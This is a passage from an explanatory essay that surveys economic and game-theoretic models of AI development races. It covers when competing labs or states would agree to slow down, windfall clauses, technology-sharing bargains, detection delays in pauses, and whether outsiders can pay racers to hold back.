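The ignored harm matters more when the danger is lower. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Racing labs then stop at 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's hurdle, and the rule reduces the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. Removing the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%. The rule would increase the labs' expected payoff by roughly a fifth, compared with more than tripling it in the main case. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, labs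 would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize.

Gan also describes an arrangement that removes both causes without setting any speed. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, all of them would advance together, so none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. They would then choose to slow to V = r. Real publication falls well short of this, because labs release findings late and withhold some, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

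### Racing for a prize that is not worth having

The gain depends on the number of racers. In Gan's calibration, two labs finish in about 28 months and run a 53% risk, while four labs put the maximum 95% of their computing power into research, finish in 15 months and run an 81% risk. Gan assumes here that the total danger at a given speed stays the same as labs join. If each new lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as more join, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

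In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion by modelling a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Gan holds safety spending fixed, but the firms in this model must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes to speed and the risk of doom rises.

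They also find a critical market size above which AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, yet the firms go on racing. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Three equally matched firms are racing, and there is a 60% chance of doom whichever one wins. Doom costs every firm 100, including any that has dropped out. Without doom, the winner gains 100 and the others get nothing. The winner can therefore expect 40 − 60 = −20, and a loser can expect −60. Each firm has a one-in-three chance of winning, so it expects about −47 if it races and −60 if it drops out while the others race. Nobody drops out, though each firm would get 0 if all three stopped.

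Racers have most to gain from a common rule in this case, since each would rather the race had never started. Bueno de Mesquita likewise argues in the Harris School's article that firms calling for industry-wide rules may be acting in their own interest, because a limit on everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to neglect safety. Tan applies similar reasoning to the United States and China in *The Suicide Region*. If ruin would strike both sides whoever deployed first, it doesn't affect either side's choice between going first and going second, so both may deploy at an expected loss.

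The critical size also affects what other policies do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but lowers the risk of doom when firms are few and raises it when they are many. A limit on computing power could therefore raise that risk in a market with only two or three firms, where each might have used some of the extra power for safety.

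All of this depends on the firms being among the victims. If doom in the example fell entirely on other people, the winner would expect 40 and each loser nothing. Each firm would then expect about 13 from the race, so none would want to stop it.

### When firms would agree to go faster

Competitors can also move more slowly than is best for them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms, each with an AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now, or test it and release it later. An early release shows for certain whether the product is safe, and an unsafe product comes off the market after doing harm once. A firm that releases a safe product before its rival keeps more than half the market after the rival releases its own.

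Suppose tests always detect an unsafe product, so the firms learn nothing from an early release that they couldn't learn from testing. Say each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, a safe one earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 1. Releasing early loses 0.10 on average in the first period, so the two firms together do best by waiting. But suppose the first mover keeps 80% of the market, which gives it 0.30 more than an equal split would. That bonus is worth something only if both products turn out safe.

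If the two products' faults are unrelated, both are safe about 20% of the time, and the bonus is worth 0.06. That is less than the first-period loss of 0.10, so a firm won't release early alone. If its rival releases early, the two share the market and the loss, and the bonus exceeds the firm's 0.05 share, so it releases early too. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both rush. If the products are built on the same underlying model, so that both are safe or neither is, the bonus is worth 0.135 and each firm rushes whatever the other does.

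The firms would gain from a rule in both cases. When the faults are unrelated, waiting is already an equilibrium, so the firms need only assure each other that they will wait. When the products share a model, the firms need an umpire to enforce the rule, as the companies in Game 1 do.

The result can reverse when tests are imperfect. Suppose the products share a model, tests detect 80% of unsafe products, the chance of a fault is 59%, and the first mover keeps only 60% of the market. The first firm's release then also tests the other firm's product. A firm that releases first alone expects a payoff of 0.066, while the firm that waits expects 0.164. If both wait, each expects 0.099, so neither goes first, even though each would expect 0.115 if both released early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. These firms would therefore sign an agreement to release sooner.

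Such a rule might seriously harm everyone else. When the harm to society is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, Choi and colleagues find that society does best if neither firm releases early. In that case, an agreement between the firms would remove a delay that had protected the public by accident.

How far this applies to AI depends on whether a firm can withdraw a dangerous product in time. Choi and colleagues assume it can, which is plausible for a faulty product but much less so for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys everything the labs hoped to win, so no rival can learn from it. Firms are more likely to wait for one another when mistakes are survivable.

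### When the danger falls on outsiders

In Gan's main case, every catastrophe harms every lab. Some dangers fit this description, since an AI system that killed everyone would kill its developers too. But a model that helped criminals attack hospitals could do enormous damage while its developer stayed in business. The extension below, including its figures, is not part of Gan's paper. It is a calculation, using Gan's equations, of the rule the labs would choose if some of the danger did not affect them.

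Let φ be the racers' share of the harm, here the fraction of the hazard that destroys the labs' own stakes. The other catastrophes hit only outsiders, and the labs carry on. Under a common rule the labs' combined payoff becomes

e<sup>−φH(x)</sup> × e<sup>−rT(x)</sup> × (Π + NB).

Its logarithm changes by −φH′ + rτ, so the best rule for the labs satisfies φH′ = rτ, or

V = r/φ.

If the labs bear a third of the danger, they will accept a month of delay only if it avoids three times as much hazard as it would have to if they bore all of it. Dividing by φ in the same way changes the race condition to V = [Nr + κ(N − 1)π]/φ. With κ unchanged, racing labs go at their maximum speed at every value of φ below 1 in the table, and the race lasts 15 months with an 81% chance of catastrophe. The last column compares the labs' expected payoff under their best rule with their payoff from racing at the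 same φ.

| Racers' share of the harm, φ | Hurdle, r/φ | Months to finish under the labs' best rule | Probability of catastrophe under that rule | Labs' gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 69 | 6% | 230% |
| 1/3 | 0.75% | 55 | 12% | 50% |
| 1/11 | 2.75% | 37 | 33% | 6% |
| 1/20 | 5% | 28 | 53% | 1% |
| 1/33 (about 0.03) | 8.3% | 18 | 75% | 0.05% |

In the last row, the labs agree on a common rule and all follow it, yet they move as fast as the racing labs in Gan's main calibration. The chance of catastrophe is 75%, and almost all of the harm would fall on other people.

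As φ falls, the labs' gain from the truce shrinks even faster than the protection it gives. At φ = 1/11, the truce would still reduce the risk from 81% to 33%, but it would be worth only 6% to the labs. At φ = 1/33, it would be worth 0.05%, so almost any cost of negotiating or inspecting would prevent the truce.

A moderate loss of exposure does much less damage. Labs that bear a third of the danger would still choose a rule that took 55 months and left a 12% risk. The φ at which the truce stops helping depends on the size of the danger. In Gan's 25% scenario, the labs' best rule allows the original racing speed once φ falls to about one seventh.

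Suppose φ instead means that every catastrophe hits the labs but destroys only a fraction φ of what they own. The hurdle for the truce is then even higher than r/φ, because labs that expect to keep most of their value after a disaster have less reason to wait. Labs that underestimate the danger behave the same way. If they believe the hazard is a third of its true size, they choose the rule in the second row, even though they bear all of the danger.

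*Cooperating against Catastrophe* supports the same conclusion for firms that can keep adjusting their speed in response to each other. In its model, disaster harms the two firms only by ending their profits. When strategies depend only on current capabilities and safety, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not if the hazard is low, both are equilibria if it is intermediate, and only pacing is if it is high. If only some disasters ended the firms' profits, the firms would act as if the hazard were lower, which could move them from pacing to racing. Conversely, the paper notes that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took some of society's losses into account.

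Making firms pay for more of the harm would raise φ, but they should not always pay for all of it. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm chooses the socially best release date when the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefit it keeps as profit. If customers gain 3 for every 1 the firm earns, the firm keeps a quarter of the benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it paid for all the harm, it would wait too long. A low φ is therefore most worrying when firms keep most of the benefits and other people bear most of the danger.

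Now suppose the labs are fully exposed again, but outsiders also have something to lose. Let J = Π + NB be the labs' total stake, and let L be the outsiders' stake, which a catastrophe would destroy and which does not depend on when the AI arrives. A rule that counts everyone maximises

e<sup>−H(x)</sup> × [e<sup>−rT(x)</sup>J + L].

Setting the derivative to zero gives H′[e<sup>−rT</sup>J + L] = rτe<sup>−rT</sup>J. Dividing by τ and by the bracket gives

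V = r·s, where s = e<sup>−rT</sup>J / (e<sup>−rT</sup>J + L).

The fraction s is the labs' part of the total stake, after discounting. It is less than 1, so outsiders would want a slower rule than the labs would choose for themselves. If outsiders have nine times as much at stake as the labs, the hurdle falls from 0.25% to 0.025% a month. (Outsiders who lose from delay, like the patient in Game 3, could want a faster rule instead.)

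But the labs' self-interested truce has already reduced the risk from 75% to about 6%. Even a rule set without regard to the labs' profits could remove at most those last 6 points, so the truce achieves at least 92% of the reduction that slower research could bring. The remaining risk may still be far too high for people whose lives are at stake, and they would have good reason to press for a further reduction. They would, however, be asking the labs to extend a truce the labs already wanted, which is much easier than asking for one the labs have no reason to sign.

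The labs' decision therefore depends less on how much outsiders would lose than on whether the labs would suffer with them. If the labs share the danger, an agreement they sign for selfish reasons also protects everyone else. But they lose their reason to agree if other people would bear nearly all of the harm, however great it is.

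## Racers who would refuse or break the rule

A common rule can leave the racers better off as a group and still fail because one of them refuses it or breaks it. A racer that would lose from the rule has no reason to sign, however good the inspections are, so the others may have to compensate it. Compensation alone won't prevent cheating, because a racer can take the money and break the rule anyway. Even a racer that gains from the rule and signs willingly may gain more by cheating, so the others have to notice the cheating and respond in time.

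*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two identical countries that would both gain by slowing down together, although each is tempted to speed up. Because the countries are identical, a rule that treats them alike helps both or neither, and cheating is the main obstacle to a rule that helps. In most real races, however, one racer is ahead, so a rule that treats them alike may help some and not others.

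### Why a freeze can favour the leader

Suppose two racers compete for a prize worth 10. The leader has a 90% chance of winning, and the laggard has the other 10%. The race also carries a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Each rule in this table would remove that danger, but the rules divide the prize differently.

| | Leader expects | Laggard expects |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5.4 | 0.6 |
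| Both slow down and their odds stay the same | 9 | 1 |
| Both freeze where they are and the leader takes the prize | 10 | 0 |
| The leader lets the laggard draw level, then both slow down | 5 | 5 |

Both racers would sign the rule that leaves each one's odds of winning unchanged. The laggard would refuse the freeze because it would lose its only chance of winning, and the leader would refuse to let the laggard draw level. Each can therefore sincerely support "a slowdown" while rejecting the version the other proposes.

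The leader gains 4.6 from the freeze and the laggard loses 0.6, so both would be better off than racing if the leader paid the laggard any amount between 0.6 and 4.6. But if the leader pays in advance, the laggard can keep the money and go on racing. If the leader promises to pay after it wins, it will have no reason to pay by then.

### Paying the laggard in knowledge

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, suggests that the leader could offer technology as an incentive. In its model, two states research ordinary AI, and any discovery may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. This brings a permanent gain for the state that makes it first and a permanent loss for the other. Research costs money and sometimes causes a failure that harms both states. Each state also profits from its ordinary AI, and profits more from knowledge its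 rival lacks.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader can stop sharing once it reaches transformative AI. If the leader withholds a discovery before then, or the laggard resumes research, the bargain ends and the states return to competing.

The leader gives up some exclusive profits to be certain of winning. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but receives a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both have fewer failures, because only the leader does research and it shares only technology it has already tested.

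The constant gap also gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. With shared technology, a laggard two discoveries behind today will still be two behind in ten years, and its threat to resume the race will be just as serious. If the leader paid in cash instead, it would go on making discoveries while the laggard stood still, so the gap would grow. The leader would have less and less to fear from a race and would pay less and less to prevent one. Eventually the laggard might be so far behind that it would not race even without payment, and the leader would stop paying. If the laggard foresaw this, it would resume racing just before the payments ended. If the leader foresaw that move, it would stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal could collapse before it began.

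Stafford and Trager find some cases in which only a cash deal works, and a cash deal can last if discoveries come slowly. Sharing technology works better than cash when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off.

The bargain may require a gap of the right size, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their numerical examples, a laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. At a gap of two discoveries, both states prefer the bargain. At three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up.

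High stakes make this kind of bargain easier. If the harm from losing the race falls from 4 to 1 in the example, the laggard would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would never share because it no longer fears losing enough to do so. A distant laggard gives up the race even without a bargain when ordinary AI has little value, while no gap prevents a race when that value is very high. The Goldilocks effect appears at values between these, though if failures are harmful enough, a leader will share with even a very distant laggard solely to stop its research.

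Either state might also cheat in secret. Stafford and Trager first let the laggard hide its research while still receiving the leader's technology. In some cases the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. In others the laggard complies because transformative AI is too distant or failures are too damaging, and because a failure would also expose its research. They then let the leader hide its discoveries, though it must share one at fixed intervals. A bargain can still work, but it may collapse by accident. If a run of bad luck closes the gap, the leader has nothing to share, and the laggard cannot tell whether it is cheating.

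Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology. Many other states objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade. Negotiators added guarantees of access to civilian technology, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here, since some laggards were close enough to worry the superpowers and most were far enough behind to accept the offer.

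The case supports the claim that laggards demand something in return, but it supports the rest of the model less well. The leaders already had the bomb, so they were not making a deal to ensure they got it first. Security guarantees also helped persuade some states, and one historian denies that the treaty was a technology-sharing bargain. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. An AI leader would face the same problem if the knowledge it shared for ordinary uses also helped the laggard towards the forbidden breakthrough.

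### Sharing the winner's profits

A windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would also reduce the difference between winning and losing. AI companies would promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. The money would not go to the losing companies, so it would compensate them only if they would rather see it spent on those causes than kept by a rival.

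Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to an earlier model in which safety slows a firm down. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. Enmity, e, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. At e = 1 the two are equally bad, and at e = 0 a firm is as happy for its rival to win as to win itself. If all firms know one another's capabilities and the leader's capability exceeds the next firm's by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of

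s = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

Suppose e is 0.5 and Δ is 0.2. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If winning safely is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and its rival's is 0.2. Now suppose both firms have promised to donate about 71% of the prize if they win, and each regards such a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. By the formulas in Bova and colleagues' model, the leader now chooses full safety. Its expected payoff rises to 0.71 and its rival's to 0.57. The clause works because it makes losing less bad compared with winning, so the rival presses less hard and the leader can be safer without losing its place.

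A leader with a large enough lead would refuse to sign. If Δ were 0.5 in the same example, the leader would already choose full safety, so the clause would only cost it money. Firms are more willing to sign when the race is dangerous, because they have more to gain from safety. Bova and colleagues find that, in a typical case, two firms with an enmity of 0.5 that must decide before they know who will lead would pledge the entire prize if they consider the donation at most about 40% as bad as a disaster.

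A firm might still prefer to stay out while its rivals sign. Bova and colleagues therefore make the clause a joint contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs. Each firm then compares a race in which everybody has made the promise with one in which nobody has.

They also argue that the promise is credible, because firms that learn their positions during the race would usually still prefer the clause to having none. But firms make this comparison before anyone has won. Once a firm has won, keeping the promise only costs it money. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company with such profits might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader delivers its side while the laggard can still resume the race. A windfall payment is due after that threat has gone, so it depends much more on a court or government strong enough to collect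 it.

### One lab slows down alone

Even if every racer would gain from the rule and none needed compensation, a voluntary pledge would still fail in the model of three AI labs, as Gan explains. At the pace that is best for the labs jointly, another month of delay avoids far less hazard than a lab deciding for itself would require to justify the delay, so each lab would speed up again.

Gan also calculates what happens if one lab keeps the pledge and its rivals respond as they like. The restrained lab uses 0.06% of its computing power for research, the share a common rule would set. The other two reduce their shares from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction if all three labs followed the rule. Milder restraint gives a similar fraction. If the first lab uses 10%, its rivals use 46% and the probability is 68%, compared with 52% if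 all three use 10%.

The rivals slow down a little because one lab's restraint makes each of them more likely to win the prize, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe. But two evenly matched rivals also each have more to gain from a small lead than three do, which encourages them to speed up. Gan finds that a small amount of restraint by one lab slows the rivals if the prize is large compared with what a lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speeds them up if the prize is comparatively small. With three labs, the dividing line is a prize three times as large as what a lab keeps either way, which is also the ratio in Gan's main calibration. A lab therefore can't assume that its own caution will make others cautious.

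Restraint also hurts the lab that practises it. Gan's equations imply that the restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals and that its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by roughly a fifth, even though it is more likely to survive. Each rival's payoff roughly doubles, so most of the benefit from keeping the pledge goes to the labs that ignored it.

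### Stopping when the rival can see it

The labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep to it. If firms can watch each other and respond, they may be able to stop without a contract. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance at a fixed speed until they stop for good. Their question comes from remarks at Davos, where the heads of two AI companies said they would prefer a pause if their rivals paused too.

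Each firm earns a continuing profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced firm's technology determines the risk of a disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk disappears once both firms stop developing their technology. If only one stops, it still earns from the technology it has, but its profits shrink as its rival advances, and the risk remains.

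Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the more advanced firm's final technology must lie between two bounds. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper bound is where two equally advanced firms would each stop if each assumed its rival would advance no further. At the upper bound, the proportional gain in future profits from continuing for another moment no longer exceeds the risk of disaster in that moment.

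In one of their examples, continuing raises the profits of a firm level with its rival at a rate of 80% per unit of time. Better technology accounts for 30 percentage points of this, and customers taken from the rival account for the other 50. The disaster rate starts at 20% and reaches 80% after about 3.5 units of time, which is the upper bound. The lower bound is about 1.9 units.

Neither firm goes past the upper bound, because each can predict that if it stops there, its rival will stop too. At that level of danger, a firm prefers to stop once it sees that its competitor has stopped, so neither needs a promise from the other.

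The firms still continue past the point that would be best for them both. If they stopped together, neither would lose customers to the other, so only the 30% gain from better technology would matter. Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts their best common stopping point at about 1.0. But if one firm stopped there, the other would gain by continuing. Perfect observation can therefore limit a race without producing the rule the racers would choose together.

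### When each firm waits for the other

Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground during the delay while the danger continues. The table gives the values for one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, calculated from their formulas for an average delay of two years. It treats a unit of time as a year and measures values in years of current profit. The example starts at a level of danger where each firm would like to stop if its rival did.

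| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it finds out | 5.5 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.2 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never stops | 0.7 |

A firm does better by stopping first than by racing until disaster, but better still by stopping second, so each has a reason to hold out and hope the other gives in. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, though here both firms remain in danger while they wait.

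With fast enough detection, the wait is short, because outlasting the rival gains a firm only the extra profit it makes before it learns that the rival has stopped, while every moment of joint racing hurts both. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot beyond the upper bound is then roughly proportional to the average delay. If detection is too slow, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would wait too long for a response. In the example, this requires an average delay of more than 15 years, in a race that would end in disaster after one year on average. Detection therefore does not have to be especially fast to help two firms that trust each other to be rational.

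### How much trust stopping requires

The firms may not have that trust. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each rival is either rational or a "crazy type" that never stops. The values in the table then show how confident a firm must be that its rival is rational.

Suppose rational firms are expected to stop at the same moment. If the rival is rational, a firm that stops gets 10 instead of the 5.5 it would get by waiting for confirmation. If the rival is crazy, the firm gets 0.7 instead of 1.2. Stopping is worthwhile if the rival has at least about a 9% chance of being rational. That threshold rises to about 17% if the firm has to stop first and wait for a rational rival to follow. Stopping then gets the firm 3.2 instead of 1.2 if the rival is rational, and the loss is the same if the rival is crazy.

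These two thresholds separate three regions of trust:

- Below 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may all stop at once or may all race forever. Both are equilibria, and neither firm will go first.
- Above 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Two rational firms may still fail to stop, but the probability falls quickly as trust rises. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that the other is rational, it is below 5%.

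Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also tempts firms to break an arrangement to stop together, because each loses less by waiting to confirm that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops.

Suppose a firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay is three years, rational firms can still stop together, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If it is one year, waiting is attractive enough that they can no longer stop together, but stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it is six months, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by stopping first. The improvement is small at first, since the firms may still be very likely to race.

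Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement less safe, but in this example it does so only if firms are almost sure that their rivals are fanatics, which makes the risk a poor reason to avoid monitoring. If there is an even chance that the rival is rational, any average delay below about seven years rules out perpetual racing. These thresholds are low because the danger is so great, and a milder danger would require more trust.

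Fudenberg and Koh's model also leaves out harm to outsiders, and the danger matters to the firms only because it destroys their own profits. The model can be extended to include disasters that hit only outsiders and let the firms carry on, by replacing the disaster rate in its formulas with the rate of disasters that affect the firms. If fewer than half of the disasters in the example struck the firms, each firm would keep going even after seeing its rival stop. If fewer than a quarter did, the firms would not want to stop together either. In both cases, better detection would not protect outsiders, because a firm that saw its rival stop would still keep going.

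### Cheating during a pause

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops cannot restart. A real pause may be easier to reverse, which would let a racer punish cheating but also cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers two countries that stop advancing AI capabilities while they continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader stays paused until it detects the breach and restarts, or until the agreement ends, and by then the follower may have caught up.

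The time the leader has to detect a breach and respond shrinks even if both countries comply. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the same gap in capability takes less time to close. In the paper's calibration, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start, 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two years. A leader that needs ten months to detect a breach and respond would be safe at first but not a year later, unless the pause was about to end. A long agreement therefore needs inspections that get faster, an earlier planned restart or some other safeguard.

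Detection may also fail to deter cheating. A country that has secretly advanced may be better off than if it had complied, even after the other side finds out. Whether it complies depends on how much it can gain before the other side responds and how much the response takes away.

### How people play when they fall behind

A racer may become more dangerous because it is behind, even if it has not broken any rule. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners because that is its only chance of winning. The shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up. If the states are less hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, the risk rises when it catches up. Freezing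 the leader's advantage could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile the states are and how far behind the laggard is.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a position. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, grouped in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were tied.

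A player who chose Unsafe could lose everything they had earned, but only if they won or tied. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Players have a strong incentive to cheat on an understanding to play Safe. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, and two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of losing it, and can expect about 99 points.

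The experimenters had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players did not choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han later added the 10% condition and found more Unsafe choices in it than in either of the other two.

The results about competition come from exploratory analyses, which the experimenters designed after their original predictions failed. The clearest result is that players tended to copy their opponents' previous choices. In the simpler statistical models, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round.

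The finding in the title is much less secure. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was only just statistically significant in one full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). By contrast, players who had chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again when they were ahead. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads between rivals than that falling behind causes it. Even the evidence for spread is correlational, since each choice depended on the whole earlier course of the game.

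The players had not agreed to any rule, and their Unsafe choices endangered only their own earnings. People might behave differently if they had made a promise, or if their choices could hurt a third person.

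## Whether outsiders can pay racers to slow down

The companies in Game 2 prefer the race to the truce, so no umpire or inspector will get them to sign. Paying them might work, since the truce would save C 8 points and the companies would lose only 2 between them.

### Coase's argument

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) argued that when a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, the harm is reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours harms the factory. Most economists at the time thought the factory's owner should be liable for the damage, but Coase thought people have to decide which harm to avoid. If the two sides can bargain, whoever has more to lose can pay the other to give way.

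Economists later turned this argument into the Coase theorem, a name that George Stigler introduced in 1966, according to *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009). Under the theorem, people who can bargain without cost will agree on a Pareto-efficient outcome, which will be the same whoever holds the legal rights at the start.

Game 2 fits both claims once payments are possible. If the companies have the right to race, C can pay them to stop. If C has the right to forbid the race, the companies can't afford to buy its permission. The plants finish their tests in both cases, and the legal rights determine only whether C has to pay.

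However, the theorem requires clear legal rights, enforceable contracts and bargaining that costs nothing. Everyone affected must also take part, and those who would pay must have the money. For example, a neighbour who would lose 8 but has only 1 cannot buy a truce that costs 2.

Coase did not mean to offer a theorem. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, describes the costless bargains as a convenient fiction that Coase used to expose what he saw as an equally fictional theory of externalities. McKelvey and Page (1999) argue that a formally correct version of the theorem needs assumptions too restrictive to be of much use for policy, and that more plausible assumptions change its conclusions. So the theorem can't settle whether outsiders will succeed in paying racers to slow down, which depends on how many people have to agree and what each can get by refusing.

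### One buyer and two racers

C could offer the companies a joint contract. If either refuses, both return to the race and get 3 each. Under the truce each gets 2, so a payment of just over 1 to each is enough for both to accept.

Separate contracts cost C more. If B has signed and A has not, A can race alone and get 4, so C must pay A just over 2 to slow down. The same goes for B.

| | Payment to each company | Total payment | C's payoff after paying |
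|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Separate contracts | just over 2 | just over 4 | about −4 |
| Joint contract | just over 1 | just over 2 | about −2 |

Either kind of contract leaves C better off. Paying only one company would help C less, since C would spend just over 2 to avoid a loss of 4 and end up with about −6.

The joint contract is cheaper but harder to enforce. Suppose C pays each company only when it has finished its tests. Under separate contracts, a company gets just over 4 by complying, slightly more than it could get by cheating, so the payment is enough to make it comply. Under the joint contract, it gets just over 3 by complying and 4 by racing, even without the payment, so C would also need a court that could fine a cheat at least 1.

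The low price also depends on a threat that C may not want to carry out. C threatens to let both companies race if A refuses the joint contract, but C would then lose 8. It could limit its loss to about 6 by paying B just over 2 to hold back alone. If A expects this, it will refuse the joint contract so that it can race alone for a payoff of 4. To get the lower price, C has to rule out a second deal in advance, perhaps by giving the money to a trustee who may release it only when both companies have signed. Without such a commitment, C will probably have to pay the higher price, but it will still lose only half as much as it would in the race.

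### What each racer could get by refusing

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, gives a general account of why separate contracts can fail. One party makes public offers to several others, and each one's payoff depends on what the rest have signed. The party making the offers has to leave every signer at least as well off as that signer would be after refusing alone. It therefore chooses the set of contracts x that maximises

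W(x) − R(x),

where W is the total payoff of everyone in the negotiation and R is the sum of what each of the others could get by refusing while the rest went ahead.

In Game 2, W is −2 if C buys no restraint, 1 if C buys it from one company and 4 if C buys it from both. The corresponding values of R are 6, 7 and 8. C's payoffs, W − R, are therefore −8, −6 and −4, the same as before, so C buys restraint from both companies.

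If each untested plant harms C by 1.5 instead of 4, the race harms C by 3 in total. The truce lowers the companies' combined payoff by 2, so it is still better for the three together. As C buys more restraint, W rises from 3 to 3.5 to 4, but R still rises from 6 to 7 to 8. C's payoff therefore falls from −3 to −3.5 to −4, so it buys none. R rises because each company that signs makes refusal more profitable for the other, and C has to match that profit.

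Segal shows that this tendency is general. Under fairly mild conditions, the buyer contracts for too little if signing benefits those who do not sign, and too much if it harms them. The distortion disappears if the buyer can make each contract depend on everyone's answer, because it can then respond to a refusal with the worst outcome for whoever refused. The worst C can do to a company that refuses is to let its rival race, which is what happens under the joint contract. R is then 6 whatever C buys, and C pays for the truce even when each plant harms it by only 1.5.

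Like most work on the subject, Segal's analysis assumes that the buyer can commit to its offers. There is reason to doubt this when the buyer is also the victim, because carrying out a threat like C's hurts the victim most.

### Eight neighbours instead of one

Most races harm more than one person. Suppose eight people live beside the plants, and each loses 1 if both companies race. Together they lose 8, as C did, and a joint contract still costs just over 2. But none of them would pay that much alone to avoid losing 1, and each would prefer that the others pay.

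Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier accounts of the Coase theorem missed this because they did not take "voluntary" seriously enough. If bargaining is voluntary, people first decide separately whether to take part, and only those who do can bargain. Even if the bargaining then goes perfectly, too few people may have chosen to take part.

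Assume the neighbours who join share the cost equally. The truce is worth 1 to each neighbour and costs slightly more than 2 in total, so two neighbours would not pay for it. Three would pay about ⅔ each and come out about ⅓ ahead. The deal therefore needs at least three neighbours, and anyone who does not join when three others do gets the full 1 without paying.

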